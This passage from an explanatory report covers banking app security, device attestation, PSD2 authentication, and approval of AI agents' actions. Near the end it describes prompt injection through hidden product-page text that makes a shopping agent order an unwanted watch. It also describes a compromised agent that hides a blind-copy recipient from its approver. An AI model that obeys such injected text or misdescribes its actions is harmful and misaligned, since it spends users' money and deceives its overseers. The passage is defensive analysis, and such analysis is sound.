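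In the catalogue's example, a server accepts one command that logs a user in and another that changes a user's address. The client sends the second command only after the first has succeeded, so the server doesn't check that the user has logged in before changing the address. Someone who removes the login step from the client can change other people's addresses, which at a bank could let them redirect a customer's new payment card.

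MITRE recommends repeating every client-side check on the server. It also advises designers to manage trust in one central place, because a programmer who has to add the same check to many paths may forget one. Client-side checks can still help reveal an attack. If the app never lets anyone enter more than 1,000 euros and the server receives a request for 5,000, something other than the normal app probably produced it.

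A public vulnerability database, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, lists 285 vulnerabilities under this number. One entry, from January 2026, describes a website plugin for prize draws in which the server accepted the visitor's own message about which prize he had won. The count is a poor guide to how common the weakness is at banks, because such databases mainly cover products that many organisations install and would rarely include a flaw in one bank's own server.

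### The flaws at N26

The best-documented banking case is N26, a Berlin bank that offers its accounts through a smartphone app. Vincent Haupert, a security researcher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, examined it in 2016, when the bank had about 500,000 customers. *Paying the Price for Disruption* (Haupert, Maier and Müller, 2017) describes the results, which the researchers obtained on their own group's accounts.

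One flaw was a plain instance of CWE-602. Customers could use Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to make payments of up to 25 euros each and 200 euros a day without a transaction code. N26 intended to allow this only from the customer's paired phone, which held a secret key that the bank could recognise. The app blocked these payments on any other phone. But the server handled them through a separate entry point that did not check which phone had sent the request, so any program with the customer's login could make them.

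The researchers also tested the bank's fraud detection, which according to N26 recognised irregularities immediately. They made more than 2,000 Siri payments in 30 minutes, or more than one a second, which is far faster than anyone can speak. All of them went through. More than three weeks later, N26 contacted the recipient of the money rather than the sender. Haupert and his co-authors treat the 200-euro daily ceiling as binding even on an attacker, so the server did cap the loss on each account. But a ceiling on the sum does not limit the number of payments or check whether a person is making them.

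Another flaw let an attacker change a transfer's payee and amount without the customer noticing. For an ordinary transfer, the server sent an encrypted code to the paired phone, where the customer approved the transfer. The server did not send the payee and amount with the code, so the app displayed what the customer had typed. If an attacker altered the request on its way to the bank, the customer could see 10 euros for Alice on the screen and approve 200 euros for a stranger. The attacker needed control over the phone's connection, which malware with high privileges could obtain.

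N26's procedure for pairing a new phone failed even though the server made the decisions. It required four proofs: access to the customer's email, a PIN, a number printed on the payment card, and a code sent to the old phone's number. Haupert and colleagues found that an attacker with only the login details could get past all four. The server disclosed information that was supposed to prove possession of something, and it did not limit guesses at the five-digit code, which an attacker could find in about five minutes on average. The attacker could then use the new phone to confirm any transfer and request an instant overdraft of up to 2,000 euros.

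The researchers chose N26's Android app as their main target because it had no defences against analysis, so they could easily work out the protocol. Protection inside the app would have slowed them down, but the server would still have lacked the necessary checks.

In the notes to his talk *Shut Up and Take My Money!*, Haupert (2016) says he reported the flaws to N26 on 25 September 2016 and considers all of them closed by 13 December. Fortune (2016) reported N26's statement that the flaws had affected no customers. A study of one bank cannot show how common such flaws were, and this one describes systems that N26 repaired ten years ago.

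### Checks inside the app

Banks can correct flaws like N26's on the server, but the server has trouble detecting malware that operates the genuine app. If a hostile program waits until the customer has logged in and then presses the buttons for a transfer of 900 euros, the request has her valid token, names her own account and stays within her limit. The server can at best detect that the payee is new or the pattern is unusual. The best reason for having a check on the phone is that it may be able to detect the hostile program itself.

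Root detection looks for files, permissions and installed programs that an unmodified phone would not have. Tamper detection examines the developer's digital signature on the app, which changes when someone else alters and repackages the app. Other checks look for debuggers, which can pause a program and inspect it, and for hooking tools, which intercept its functions while it runs. Obfuscation rewrites the code with meaningless names, encrypted text and convoluted logic to make these checks harder for an attacker to find. Runtime application self-protection (RASP) products combine many of these measures and react by warning the user, closing the app or reporting to the bank.

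The main standard for these protections comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security. The resilience section of its Mobile Application Security Verification Standard (MASVS) has four parts: checking the integrity of the platform, preventing tampering, hindering analysis of the code, and hindering analysis of the running app. *Bridging the Mobile Trust Gap* (2025) matches individual protections to these parts and presents them as a contribution to defence in depth, in which several layers back each other up. This is a modest claim, compatible with an attacker eventually defeating any one layer.

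In-app checks can make an attack more work, because somebody has to find and disable them, perhaps again after each update. They also produce signals that the bank's server can use. For example, if the app reports that a phone is rooted, the server might require extra confirmation or hold a large transfer for review.

However, a report that the phone is rooted is more informative than a report that it is sound. An attacker has little reason to make a sound phone look rooted, so a report of rooting is probably true. A report that the phone is sound could come from an altered app as easily as from an unaltered one. Signed verdicts from the phone's hardware or its maker are meant to make that report informative too.

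### Measurements of in-app protection

In 2017 Haupert and his colleague Nicolas Schneider examined Promon Shield, a leading RASP product. According to their university, FAU (2017), they wrote software that completely switched off its protection in 31 financial apps, including those of the Sparkasse, Volksbank and Raiffeisenbank groups. *Honey, I Shrunk Your App Security* (Haupert, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes two successful attacks on the product, one that removed the whole protection from an app before it ran and one that disabled it while the app was running. About 100 companies were using Promon Shield to protect more than 100 million people.

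A shared product lets attackers, like defenders, spread their effort over many apps. Skilled researchers needed considerable work to analyse the protection those banks had bought, but they had to do much of that work only once for all 31 apps. The result applies to the product as it was then, and Promon may have improved it since.

In 2025, *SoK*, a much broader study by Steinböck, Troost and colleagues, examined 2,646 popular apps that exist for both Android and iPhone. It searched each app's code for signs of eight kinds of protection (seven on the iPhone, where apps have no standard way to block screenshots), then ran the app for a minute on modified devices to see what the app checked for. Finance apps averaged 6.55 of the eight protections on Android and 4.10 of the seven on the iPhone. Only 26 Android apps and one iPhone app had the full set. Hardly any app used the same protections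 on both systems, so an attacker could often choose the weaker version.

These counts overstate how far developers have deliberately defended their apps. Shopping apps scored higher than finance apps on both systems, and many of the Android protections came from libraries that developers include for other purposes. Google's service library accounted for emulator detection in 96 percent of the Android apps. A check may also be out of date. Many iPhone apps looked for general signs of jailbreaking, but none looked for a specific jailbreak of iOS 15, which Apple released in September 2021, or of any later version. Steinböck and colleagues conclude that many of the most common techniques are easy to bypass individually and may give developers and users a false sense of security.

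Their study also contains the best evidence that layered protection makes an attacker's work harder. An industry partner supplied 15 security-sensitive apps that combined such checks with obfuscation and other protective tools. Only four got through the stage of the analysis that required running the app. The main sample excluded 676 apps that failed some part of the analysis, possibly including some of the best protected ones. But these protections were resisting an automated tool that had to handle thousands of apps, while a criminal who wants to rob one bank's customers can spend months on a single app.

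*Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (Minn, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tested banking apps against a technique that criminals were already using in the malware FjordPhantom. The malware abuses Android's accessibility services, which let a program read the screen and press buttons for people who have difficulty doing so. Banking apps often check for suspicious accessibility services. FjordPhantom tricks the customer into installing a package that runs the bank's unmodified app inside an environment the malware controls, where the app's check finds nothing.

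The researchers built a harmless imitation and tried it on 83 apps from seven Asian countries and territories, and 36 of the apps (43 percent) kept running. The share was 75 percent in Singapore, where the sample had only eight apps, and below 16 percent in Japan and South Korea. The researchers put the number of people exposed at about 225 million, but they counted downloads of the 36 apps, and one person may account for several downloads.

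The test was deliberately narrow, counting an app as vulnerable if it ran normally on an ordinary phone and did not crash in the controlled environment. An app would therefore have failed if it stayed open while quietly warning the bank, and passed if it crashed only because of incompatibility. The researchers stopped each attack after bypassing the first warning and attempted no transfers, so the result covers detection on the phone but not how the banks' servers would have responded. Some of the researchers work for Promon, whose product the paper recommends as a remedy. Minn and colleagues' breakdown by type of protection also doesn't match their total, so it can't be used to tell which protections worked.

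These studies show that researchers could defeat a leading product, that protection varies widely between apps, and that a known attack got past the checks of many banks in the sample. None of them measured fraud, so a bank cannot use them to work out how much money its checks have saved. That would require comparing losses among similar customers with and without the checks.

### Liability and the customer's device

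Banks kept adding controls on the customer's side anyway, largely because of who pays for fraud. In the United States, Regulation E had made banks responsible for much of the loss from unauthorised electronic transfers since 1979. In 2005 American regulators told banks that a password alone was inadequate for risky online transactions. Some banks then began showing each customer a personal picture at login to help them recognise a false website. Within a year, researchers demonstrated an attack that relayed the picture to a false website, and user studies found that people logged in even when the picture was missing. Business customers often received small devices that generated one-time codes.

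From about 2008, malware such as Zeus worked inside the browser after the customer had logged in, so neither the picture nor the login code stopped it. Businesses that had lost money sued their banks, and a bank could have to bear the loss if an American court found that its security had not been commercially reasonable. Banks responded by using device fingerprinting to recognise a customer's usual computer and by confirming transactions through a separate channel.

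Criminals shifted to phones in the following decade, so banks bought protection for their apps and began to measure how customers type and swipe, to detect when someone else was using the phone. A fourth round of measures began around 2019, when European rules required payment codes tied to the amount and payee. Since 2024, British rules have required payment firms to reimburse many victims who were tricked into sending the money themselves.

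In each round, banks extended their defences to equipment they did not own because losses, courts or regulators gave them a reason to. This history explains why a bank may buy an imperfect check. If the bank has to reimburse victims, a check that stops only careless criminals can pay for itself. The history is weaker evidence that the checks work, because a bank may also buy them to satisfy a regulator or to have something to show a court. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to test the resilience of their systems, and Steinböck and colleagues expected it to push financial apps towards self-protection.

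### Vietnam's rule and the customers it locks out

Vietnam requires these checks. Under the State Bank of Vietnam's *Circular 77/2025/TT-NHNN* (2025), in force since 1 March 2026, a mobile banking app must close or suspend operation, and tell the customer why, when it detects signs of interference such as a debugger, an emulator, code injected into the running app, or an altered copy of the app. The app must also stop on a phone that is rooted or jailbroken, or that has an unlocked bootloader, which allows the phone to start another operating system. The circular even covers Android's debugging connection to a computer, which software developers use every day. It also makes OWASP's mobile security requirements a legal minimum.

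The Saigon Times describes the aim as stopping hackers from taking over accounts through compromised phones or software. But under the circular, the app itself enforces the rule. It will always lock out a customer who has rooted her phone and does nothing to hide it, but not a criminal who has disabled the check. The rule can still protect a customer whose phone a less capable criminal has compromised. Its effect depends on how many criminals fail to get round the check, and no published figure establishes that number.

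The circular also requires the bank to assess the app versions in use at least every three months, and to block or control transactions when it finds a serious vulnerability in one of them. The server can refuse requests from an outdated version, but it usually gets the version number from the app, and an altered app can send a newer one. Most business customers must create a payment in one step and approve it in another. If the server holds the payment until it receives the approval, an altered app cannot skip that step.

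The phone checks largely burden people who have done nothing wrong. Hai Phong News (2026) associates rooted and jailbroken phones in Vietnam with grey-market imports, which dealers sell outside the manufacturer's official channels. The owner of such a phone may not have modified it or know that anyone did. A developer can switch off the debugging connection before opening the app, but the owner of an imported phone may have to buy another one.

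Manufacturers have left many Android devices without security updates, as Haupert and colleagues noted in 2018. An owner can sometimes install a newer, maintained operating system, but this usually requires unlocking the bootloader. The circular's list of warning signs does not include missing updates, so the app may have to close on the updated phone but can keep running on an identical one with years of known flaws. A customer who activates the app on a new device, or reactivates it, must also use the latest version or the nearest one that meets the security requirements, and an old operating system may be unable to run it.

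A bank with more regulatory freedom could use the warning signs to set limits on its server. It might let a rooted phone show balances and pay familiar payees up to 100 euros a day, and require confirmation on a separate device for anything else. A customer who hid the rooting would regain only the ordinary limit of 1,000 euros, which the server would still enforce. There is little room for this under the Vietnamese circular, which requires the app to close or suspend operation. The Vietnamese bank NCB nevertheless announced that its apps may limit or deny access on phones with signs of risk.

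## Device attestation: evidence the app does not produce itself

Device attestation gives a bank better evidence about a phone than the app's own report, which an altered app can fake. An attestation is a signed statement about the state of a device or program, made by something other than the program it describes. On a phone, a protected part of the hardware or a service run by Google or Apple signs the statement, and the app only delivers it to the bank.

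A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with a private key, which stays secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the app changes a single character of the signed statement, the signature no longer matches.

### One transfer with an attestation

Suppose the customer who owes her landlord 600 euros has an Android phone, and her bank uses Play Integrity, Google's service for checking the app and phone behind a request. The exchange follows the steps in Google's *Make a standard API request*. When she taps "send", the app computes a hash of the transfer request, a short fingerprint that changes if the request does. The app passes the hash to Google's software on the phone and asks for a statement about the app and phone.

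Google's software, which runs separately from the banking app, collects evidence about the phone and sends it to Google's servers. The servers return a signed and encrypted token containing the hash and several verdicts. The app sends this token to the bank with the transfer request, and can't alter it without making it invalid.

The bank's server forwards the token to Google, which decrypts it, checks the signature and returns the contents. The server then computes the hash of the request it received. If malware changed the payee after the app hashed the request, this hash differs from the one in the token and the server refuses the transfer. The server also compares the token's timestamp with the current time and checks that Google recognises the app's name and the developer's certificate, as Google's *Integrity verdicts* recommends. It uses the verdict on the device to decide what to do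 only after these checks. The server still has to check the account, the balance and the daily limit, which the token does not cover.

Other exchanges begin with a challenge, a random number that the server sends to the app. The signed statement must contain this number, so nobody can have prepared the statement before the server chose the number. A request hash alone doesn't guarantee this, because next month's rent payment may produce the same request, and therefore the same hash, unless the app includes the request number in what it hashes.

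### Reused challenges and verdicts read inside the app

If the server accepts the same challenge twice, the freshness check no longer prevents replay. An attacker can obtain a genuinely signed statement from a sound phone on Monday and attach it to a request from an altered app on Tuesday. Google counters this in Play Integrity's standard requests by clearing the verdicts when a server tries to decode the same token repeatedly. For the older "classic" requests, the bank must track used challenges itself.

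If the app reads the verdict and tells the server the result, the server is again relying on the app's own report. An altered app can skip the reading and report success. Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* therefore warns developers not to validate the statement on the phone that produced it, because a compromised operating system could make the validation succeed. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) gives the same advice for iPhones. The mistake was common enough to shape the design of Play Integrity, which replaced SafetyNet. Under SafetyNet, apps that created challenges or checked results on the phone were open to bypass, according to *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026).

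### Key Attestation, Play Integrity and App Attest

Android Key Attestation describes a key and the phone that holds it. The app requests a key pair from the phone's protected hardware, which is isolated from the main operating system. The hardware keeps the private key and issues a certificate, a signed description of the public key and the phone's state. A chain of further certificates links this one to a Google root key that the bank already knows. The app can later sign transfers with the private key. According to Google's *Key and ID attestation*, before Android 7.0 introduced this system, a server had no reliable way to tell whether a phone kept a key in hardware, because Android's key software accepted whatever the component beneath it reported.

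Play Integrity uses Key Attestation on newer phones and adds Google's own grading. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* describes rules that took effect in May 2025. On those versions of Android, "device integrity" now requires hardware-backed proof that the bootloader is locked and that the phone runs a system Google has certified. "Strong integrity" also requires security updates from the past year. A phone with an unlocked bootloader can meet "basic integrity". Android Authority reported that app developers could previously choose whether to require hardware-backed signals.

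With Apple's App Attest, the Secure Enclave, the iPhone's protected hardware, creates a key pair. The bank's server sends a challenge, and an Apple service checks data from the device and issues an attestation for the key. The server verifies the attestation and stores the public key. The phone can then sign each sensitive request without contacting Apple. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server should check each signature, the app's identity, the challenge, and a counter that must rise with every signed request. If the counter doesn't rise, someone may be using a compromised copy of the app.

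In June 2026, Apple announced that statements from iOS 27 onwards would also contain the app's version and its launch category, which distinguishes, for example, an App Store copy from a test copy. It also extended App Attest to Macs running macOS 27. On Macs, the server must check that two protections were on, one that verifies the operating system and one that blocks changes to it.

| | Android Key Attestation | Play Integrity | App Attest |
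|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The phone's protected hardware, with a key that chains to Google's root | Google's servers | Apple's service at enrolment, then the phone's own attested key |
| What the statement covers | Where the key is stored, which system started and its patch level, the app's identity | The app's identity, installation from Google Play, the device's grade, and optionally other risky apps | Genuine Apple hardware and the app's identity, plus version and launch category from iOS 27 |
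| What it leaves out | Which other apps are running | Which system an uncertified phone runs | A separate verdict on whether an iPhone's operating system is compromised |

### What a sound verdict leaves open

None of the three systems establishes that the customer wants the payment. If malware presses the buttons in the genuine app, the app computes a correct hash of the fraudulent transfer, and every check in the exchange succeeds. The checks also succeed if a caller posing as the police persuades the customer to send the money herself. Attestation does not ensure that a request is correct either. If a programming error in the app turns 600 euros into 6,000, the app will get a valid statement for 6,000.

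Play Integrity can provide a partial check for malware through an optional verdict, which reports whether other running apps have permission to view the screen or control the phone. The verdict excludes accessibility services that Google has reviewed, so that people who depend on them don't set off warnings. However, it shows only what the other apps are able to do, so the server still can't tell whether the user or one of those apps pressed "send".

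An attacker can also use an uncompromised phone as a broker to produce valid statements for altered apps on other devices. Apple concedes in a 2026 presentation that even a compromised device could pass attestation and serve as a broker. This is hard to reconcile with its assurance in the same presentation that a verified attestation means the app is running on a secure Apple device. Binding the statement to one request helps only if the broker's software blocks signing for requests from other devices, and an attacker who controls that software can remove the block.

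Apple therefore gives the bank an approximate count of the keys that one device has attested for the bank's app in the past 30 days, and Google groups devices by how many tokens they requested in the past hour. Google's highest group is for devices that made more than 50 standard requests. Reinstalling the app several times also raises Apple's count, so Apple recommends investigating a high number rather than blocking the user. Apple says in *Assessing fraud risk* that detecting fraud with absolute certainty isn't possible.

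### Trust in the signer and its keys

With attestation, the bank no longer depends on the app to describe the phone, but the signer becomes part of the trusted computing base. Under Key Attestation, the bank must trust the phone's protected hardware, the process that supplied its signing key, and Google's root key. Anyone who extracts a signing key from a phone can sign false statements that look genuine.

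Google says it finds leaked keys through public websites, researchers' reports and analysis of attestation data. It usually adds the affected certificates to a public revocation list within several days, but may take longer if it can safely give the phones new keys or if revocation would affect many people. The bank's server will accept attestations forged with a leaked key until it has the updated list. It will then reject them, along with those from honest customers whose phones depend on the revoked key.

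Google is phasing out the attestation keys that manufacturers install in the factory. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only remotely provisioned keys, which Google supplies later and can revoke for a single phone. According to Google, only factory-installed keys have leaked. Google began using a new root key in February 2026, and since 10 April phones with remotely provisioned keys have used only the new root. Phones with factory-installed keys still use the old one, so a bank that doesn't recognise both roots will reject some legitimate phones.

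A bank also has to check which root signed the statement. Some phones from before Android 7.0 use software to produce attestations in the same format, signed with a key that appears in Android's public source code. Anyone can copy that key, so the signature is mathematically valid but proves nothing about the hardware.

The *Attestation compatibility guide* from GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, recommends pinning as a further defence. With pinning, the server remembers a key from a particular phone and requires later statements to come from that phone, so an attacker can't impersonate it using a signing key leaked from another phone. The first enrolment still needs other evidence, because the server has no earlier key to compare against.

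Standard Play Integrity requests also make the bank depend on Google's servers. If those servers go down, the bank can fail closed and refuse payments from honest customers, or fail open and accept requests without the check. For Germany's digital identity wallet, the Federal Ministry of the Interior requires classic requests, which the wallet's own server can decrypt without contacting Google. The stated reason is privacy, but decrypting locally also removes one dependence on Google, although Google still has to issue the token.

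### How many banking apps use attestation

Google's shutdown of SafetyNet in January 2025 offers some evidence of how banks handle a missing check. MacDonald and Herwig downloaded Android apps that April, including 12,847 with "bank" in the package name (the app's technical identifier). They found no reference to SafetyNet or Play Integrity in 89.7 percent of these. Of the 1,326 that referred to either, 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet. The researchers infer that these 1,005 apps either never relied on SafetyNet for anything essential or fail open.

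The researchers counted a tiny lender's app the same as a national bank's, so the figures don't mean that nine in ten bank customers lack this protection. In the study's random sample of apps, the more popular ones were also more likely to use Play Integrity. The researchers would have counted a bank that used Key Attestation directly as having no attestation, because they searched only for the other two systems.

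There is less evidence that attestation helps. Google says that apps using Play Integrity features have 80 percent less unauthorised use on average than other apps. But companies that adopt Play Integrity may also have better fraud controls on their servers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of attestation. The figure also doesn't measure money lost to bank fraud.

### Alternative operating systems and older phones

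GrapheneOS and other alternative operating systems lack Google's certification, so they fail the "device integrity" check however well they protect the phone. If a bank requires phones to pass that check, people who use these systems can't use the bank's app.

The case for requiring certification is that a bank needs some way to judge thousands of combinations of phone and software. Google says that a certified phone has passed hundreds of compatibility tests and follows Android's security model. It offers no security assurance for uncertified phones, and can't rule out that such a phone is acting as a proxy for a virtual device. A bank that has to repay stolen money may reasonably prefer to rely on a list of certified phones that someone else maintains. Google answers complaints of exclusion by saying that Play Integrity blocks nobody, since it only supplies signals and app developers decide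 how to respond.

GrapheneOS replies that certification is the wrong test. Key Attestation includes a fingerprint of the key that the phone used to verify its operating system at start-up. GrapheneOS publishes its fingerprints for each supported phone, and a bank could accept them alongside certified systems. The project argues that apps which ban it are enforcing Google's business interests rather than security. It would benefit if banks accepted its system, and the claim that this system is more secure than those banks already accept is its own. But its technical point answers part of Google's case, because a bank can distinguish an intact GrapheneOS phone from one with unknown software. Google itself argues in *High assurance digital credentials on Android* that open access to hardware attestation keeps users from being locked into a single device brand, though it is writing about digital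 identity documents.

The bank would then have to decide which projects to trust and keep their fingerprints up to date. A group of European companies wants to share that work. Johannsen (2026), in *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment*, reported in March that Volla, Murena, Iodé and Apostrophy were working together on a common standard for Google-free systems. Heise describes their UnifiedAttestation as an open-source alternative to Play Integrity. GrapheneOS rejects it as another centralised system that admits its makers' products and excludes others, so developers of alternative systems disagree over who should decide which systems to trust.

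Older phones raise a different problem. A bank has good reason to ask for recent security updates, but many of these phones no longer get any. Google estimated that its new rule would reduce "strong integrity" responses by about 14.5 percent on phones with Android 13 or later. The owners of the affected phones may simply have kept them after the manufacturer stopped supporting them.

The rule also varies by Android version. On Android 12 and earlier, "strong integrity" requires no recent update, so a phone not updated for years can still qualify, while an Android 13 phone last updated 13 months ago can't. Google recommends checking the Android version as well. Certification is a usable shortcut for a bank, but it doesn't measure how secure a phone is today, so a bank that requires only "device integrity" may admit an outdated phone and exclude an updated one, as with Vietnam's rule.

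Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* suggests a range of responses, including limited access, and Apple suggests reduced functions with closer monitoring; neither company recommends an automatic ban.

### Signed identities for AI agents

Shops and banks face a similar question when an AI agent contacts them on a customer's behalf. Websites have traditionally recognised automated visitors by the name a program gives and its internet address, but Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* points out that a program can fake both. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, proposed that agents sign their web requests instead. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced on 14 October 2025, builds on this idea.

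A customer might ask an agent to buy running shoes for up to 100 euros. When the agent visits a shop, it signs its request with a private key. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the request includes the agent's intent to look at products or buy something, and whether the customer already has an account with the shop. The request can also include payment data. The shop checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents. According to Cloudflare, the signatures expire and can't be reused, so a copy of an old request should fail.

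The shop learns that the request came from someone who holds an approved agent's key, and that nobody changed the signed parts in transit. It can then admit the agent while blocking unknown bots. If the shop passes this evidence to the bank, the bank can link a disputed payment to a particular agent. Visa's "trusted" means that Visa approved the agent before this purchase began.

The agent's signature is weaker evidence than device attestation in one respect, because the agent's side produces it. It identifies the sender but not the state of the software that sent the request. The customer may not sign anything. According to Legal Context Protocol's *Visa TAP Integration*, a third-party description, the agent uses the same key to sign the request, the customer's information and the payment details. The shop therefore can't treat the three signatures as independent evidence.

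Suppose a product page contains hidden text stating that the customer has changed her mind and wants a 900-euro watch. If the agent follows it and orders the watch, its signature is as valid as it would have been for the shoes. A fuller attestation, covering the agent's exact model and program code, would not expose the deception either, because prompt injection leaves both unchanged. To refuse the order, the shop or the bank needs evidence of what the customer asked for, such as a spending mandate she signed herself.

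## Confirming an action on a separate device or channel

A valid signature from an app or an agent does not show what the customer wants. The bank can ask her, but her answer is useful only if she sees the payment exactly as the bank will execute it, through a device or channel that the program requesting the payment can't alter. Her approval must also be valid for that payment alone.

### A code that fits one payment

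Suppose the customer has a small device that shares a secret key K with her bank. The device displays the payee and the amount, and if she agrees, it computes

code = MAC_K(payee, amount, counter)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that turns a message and a secret key, K, into a short code. Someone without K cannot compute the code for a new message, even after seeing the codes for many others. The counter rises with each payment, so this month's rent and next month's get different codes.

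The customer wants to send her landlord 600 euros, and the counter stands at 42. Her device computes MAC_K(landlord, 600, 42), say 481907, and she types this code into the banking app. Malware in the app replaces the landlord's account with a thief's and sends the request with her code. The bank computes MAC_K(thief, 600, 42) from the payment it is about to make, gets 036552, and refuses the payment because the codes differ. If the malware guesses a six-digit code, it has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and European rules allow at most five failed attempts in a row before the bank must block further ones.

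The malware can also change the payee earlier, before the details reach the device. The device then shows the thief's account and computes a code for it. Unless the customer reads the display and stops, they will type in a matching code and the bank will pay the thief. The code is just as useless if the display shows the landlord while the code approves a payment to someone else, as could happen at N26.

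Because the bank also holds K, it could have produced the code itself, so the code can't prove to a court that the customer approved the payment. A digital signature can prove this if her device alone holds the private key. The European rules permit either method. Their recitals, which EU Monitor reproduces, list one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic means.

### chipTAN step by step

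Customers of many German banks can use chipTAN. A TAN is a transaction number, the code that approves one payment, and the separate device is a TAN generator, a pocket card reader with its own display. REINER SCT's *chipTAN-QR*, a description by a maker of these generators, gives the following steps for the newest version:

1. The customer enters the landlord's account and 600 euros in her online banking and selects chipTAN QR.
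2. She puts her bank card into the generator and uses it to scan the QR code on the screen.
3. The generator shows the payment details on its own display, and she checks and confirms them.
4. The generator displays a TAN, which she types into the online banking page.

According to REINER SCT's *chipTAN*, the chip on the bank card calculates the TAN, so a thief who steals only the generator gains nothing. In the manual version, the customer types the account number and amount into the generator. REINER SCT also describes generators that connect to the computer by cable and send the TAN automatically, but the customer still checks the details on the generator and presses its OK key.

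If malware on the customer's computer changes the payee before the order reaches the bank, the bank's QR code describes the altered order and the generator displays the thief's account. If the malware also replaces that code with one containing the landlord's details, the display looks right, but the TAN doesn't match the altered order at the bank. The customer should compare the display with something the malware can't change, such as her paper lease, because an invoice on the same computer may already contain the thief's account number.

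BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, considers the procedure very secure because it uses two independent devices and the generator has no internet connection. BSI is more cautious about codes sent by text message, because criminals can intercept the message or use a duplicate of the customer's SIM card.

### Articles 5 and 9 of the European rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the technical standards under PSD2, the EU's second payment services directive. It defines strong customer authentication as a check of at least two elements from different categories: something the customer knows (such as a PIN), has (such as a card), or is (such as a fingerprint). The check produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once.

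For remote electronic payments, Article 5 adds a requirement called dynamic linking. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. The code the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee she originally agreed to, and any change to either must invalidate it. The bank must also protect the information displayed to her from alteration, because the formula that generates the code can't do that alone.

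The requirement is looser for batches. If the customer pays her landlord 600 euros and a plumber 300 in one batch, the code only has to be specific to the total of 900 and the two payees. A program could swap the two amounts without changing the total or the payees, so a bank whose code covers only these has to protect the individual amounts in some other way.

Article 9 requires the elements to be independent, so that the breach of one does not compromise the reliability of the others. If the customer uses an element, or the code itself, on a multi-purpose device such as a phone, the bank must reduce the risk that someone compromises that device. The article lists three measures: separate secure execution environments on the device, mechanisms to ensure that nobody has altered the software or the device, and mechanisms to limit the consequences if somebody has.

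### Two apps on one phone

Many customers enter a payment in one app and approve it in another on the same phone, and some do both in a single app. Malware with full control of the phone can defeat both steps by changing the payee in the banking app, showing the intended payee's name in the confirmation app, and approving the payment itself. Keeping the approval key in the phone's protected hardware stops the malware from copying the key, but not from using it to approve the wrong payment. BSI advises customers to generate TANs on a separate device where possible.

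Both sides of the dispute can cite Article 9. Its first paragraph, read strictly, seems to rule out an arrangement in which one piece of malware defeats everything. But the next two paragraphs would have little purpose if banks could not use a single phone. Banks can also argue that a customer who has left her code generator at home can't pay. Against malware on the phone, though, a separate device is clearly stronger, because the measures in Article 9 depend partly on detecting alterations, and researchers have repeatedly got past such checks in banking apps.

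The EU's new payment rules, a Payment Services Regulation and a third directive, are unlikely to push banks towards a second device. Binar's *PSD3 PSR end of PSD2 era*, a secondary summary, reports that the rules would allow both authentication elements to be biometric. This would make it easier to rely on one device, because a single phone can check a face and a fingerprint. Negotiators reached a political agreement in November 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*. In the summer of 2026, the law firm Dudkowiak reported that Parliament's second reading was still to come and expected the rules to apply from about 2028.

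Freshfields reports that the rules will also expressly require strong authentication for changes to spending limits and contact details. A program that has taken over the customer's session would then need her confirmation to raise her limit.

### Approving an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask their user for approval before they send money, delete files or email strangers. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, apply the lesson of dynamic linking to these requests. In their view, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce the approval, and only if it covers exactly the action the system then executes.

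The value of a confirmation depends heavily on who writes the text that the person approves. In one test by Kodathala and his co-authors, a user asks an agent to email a report to his boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to an address of its own and omits the copy from its otherwise truthful description of the email. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when given this description. All 15 refused when shown a card that a separate gateway had generated from the tool call itself, with both recipients in the title.

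Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30 percent when they read the agent's description and 98 percent when they read the gateway's card. When reading the card, they also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the researchers had used placeholder text instead of real messages. No people took part, so the figures reflect the information in each text but not how carefully a person would read it.

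Even an accurate card isn't enough if the arguments can change after the user approves them. A user might approve paying a plumber 50 euros, and the software might then pay someone else 5,000. Kodathala and colleagues tested software that runs agents and found that, in four of the eight systems where they could measure it, what executed could be changed after approval. Their own gateway stores the tool call, has the user's phone sign a hash of it, and executes only the stored version. In scripted tests, substituted arguments got through every time when the approval named only the session, and never when it was bound to the call.

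The agent must also be unable to reach the channel through which the approval arrives. If the user approves by typing "yes" in a chat, anyone who can write in that chat can approve. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the outsider who had requested it. In their experiments, a second device had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer. However, they did not test an attacker who controlled that computer's display, which is the case where a second device would matter.

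In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user confirms a payment on what the protocol calls a trusted surface, a component that displays the payment's contents, records her decision and signs the payment with her authority, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026). The arrangement is weaker if she is absent. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) describes how she then signs only constraints in advance, and the agent later signs the exact payment within them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that even a payment she signed herself may not be the purchase she originally asked for.

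A person who sees the exact action may still be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it allows everything the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products consist of a raw command on a single line. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Deleting a folder is harmless if there is a backup, but the prompt won't show that the agent deleted the backup earlier.

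### How often people approve

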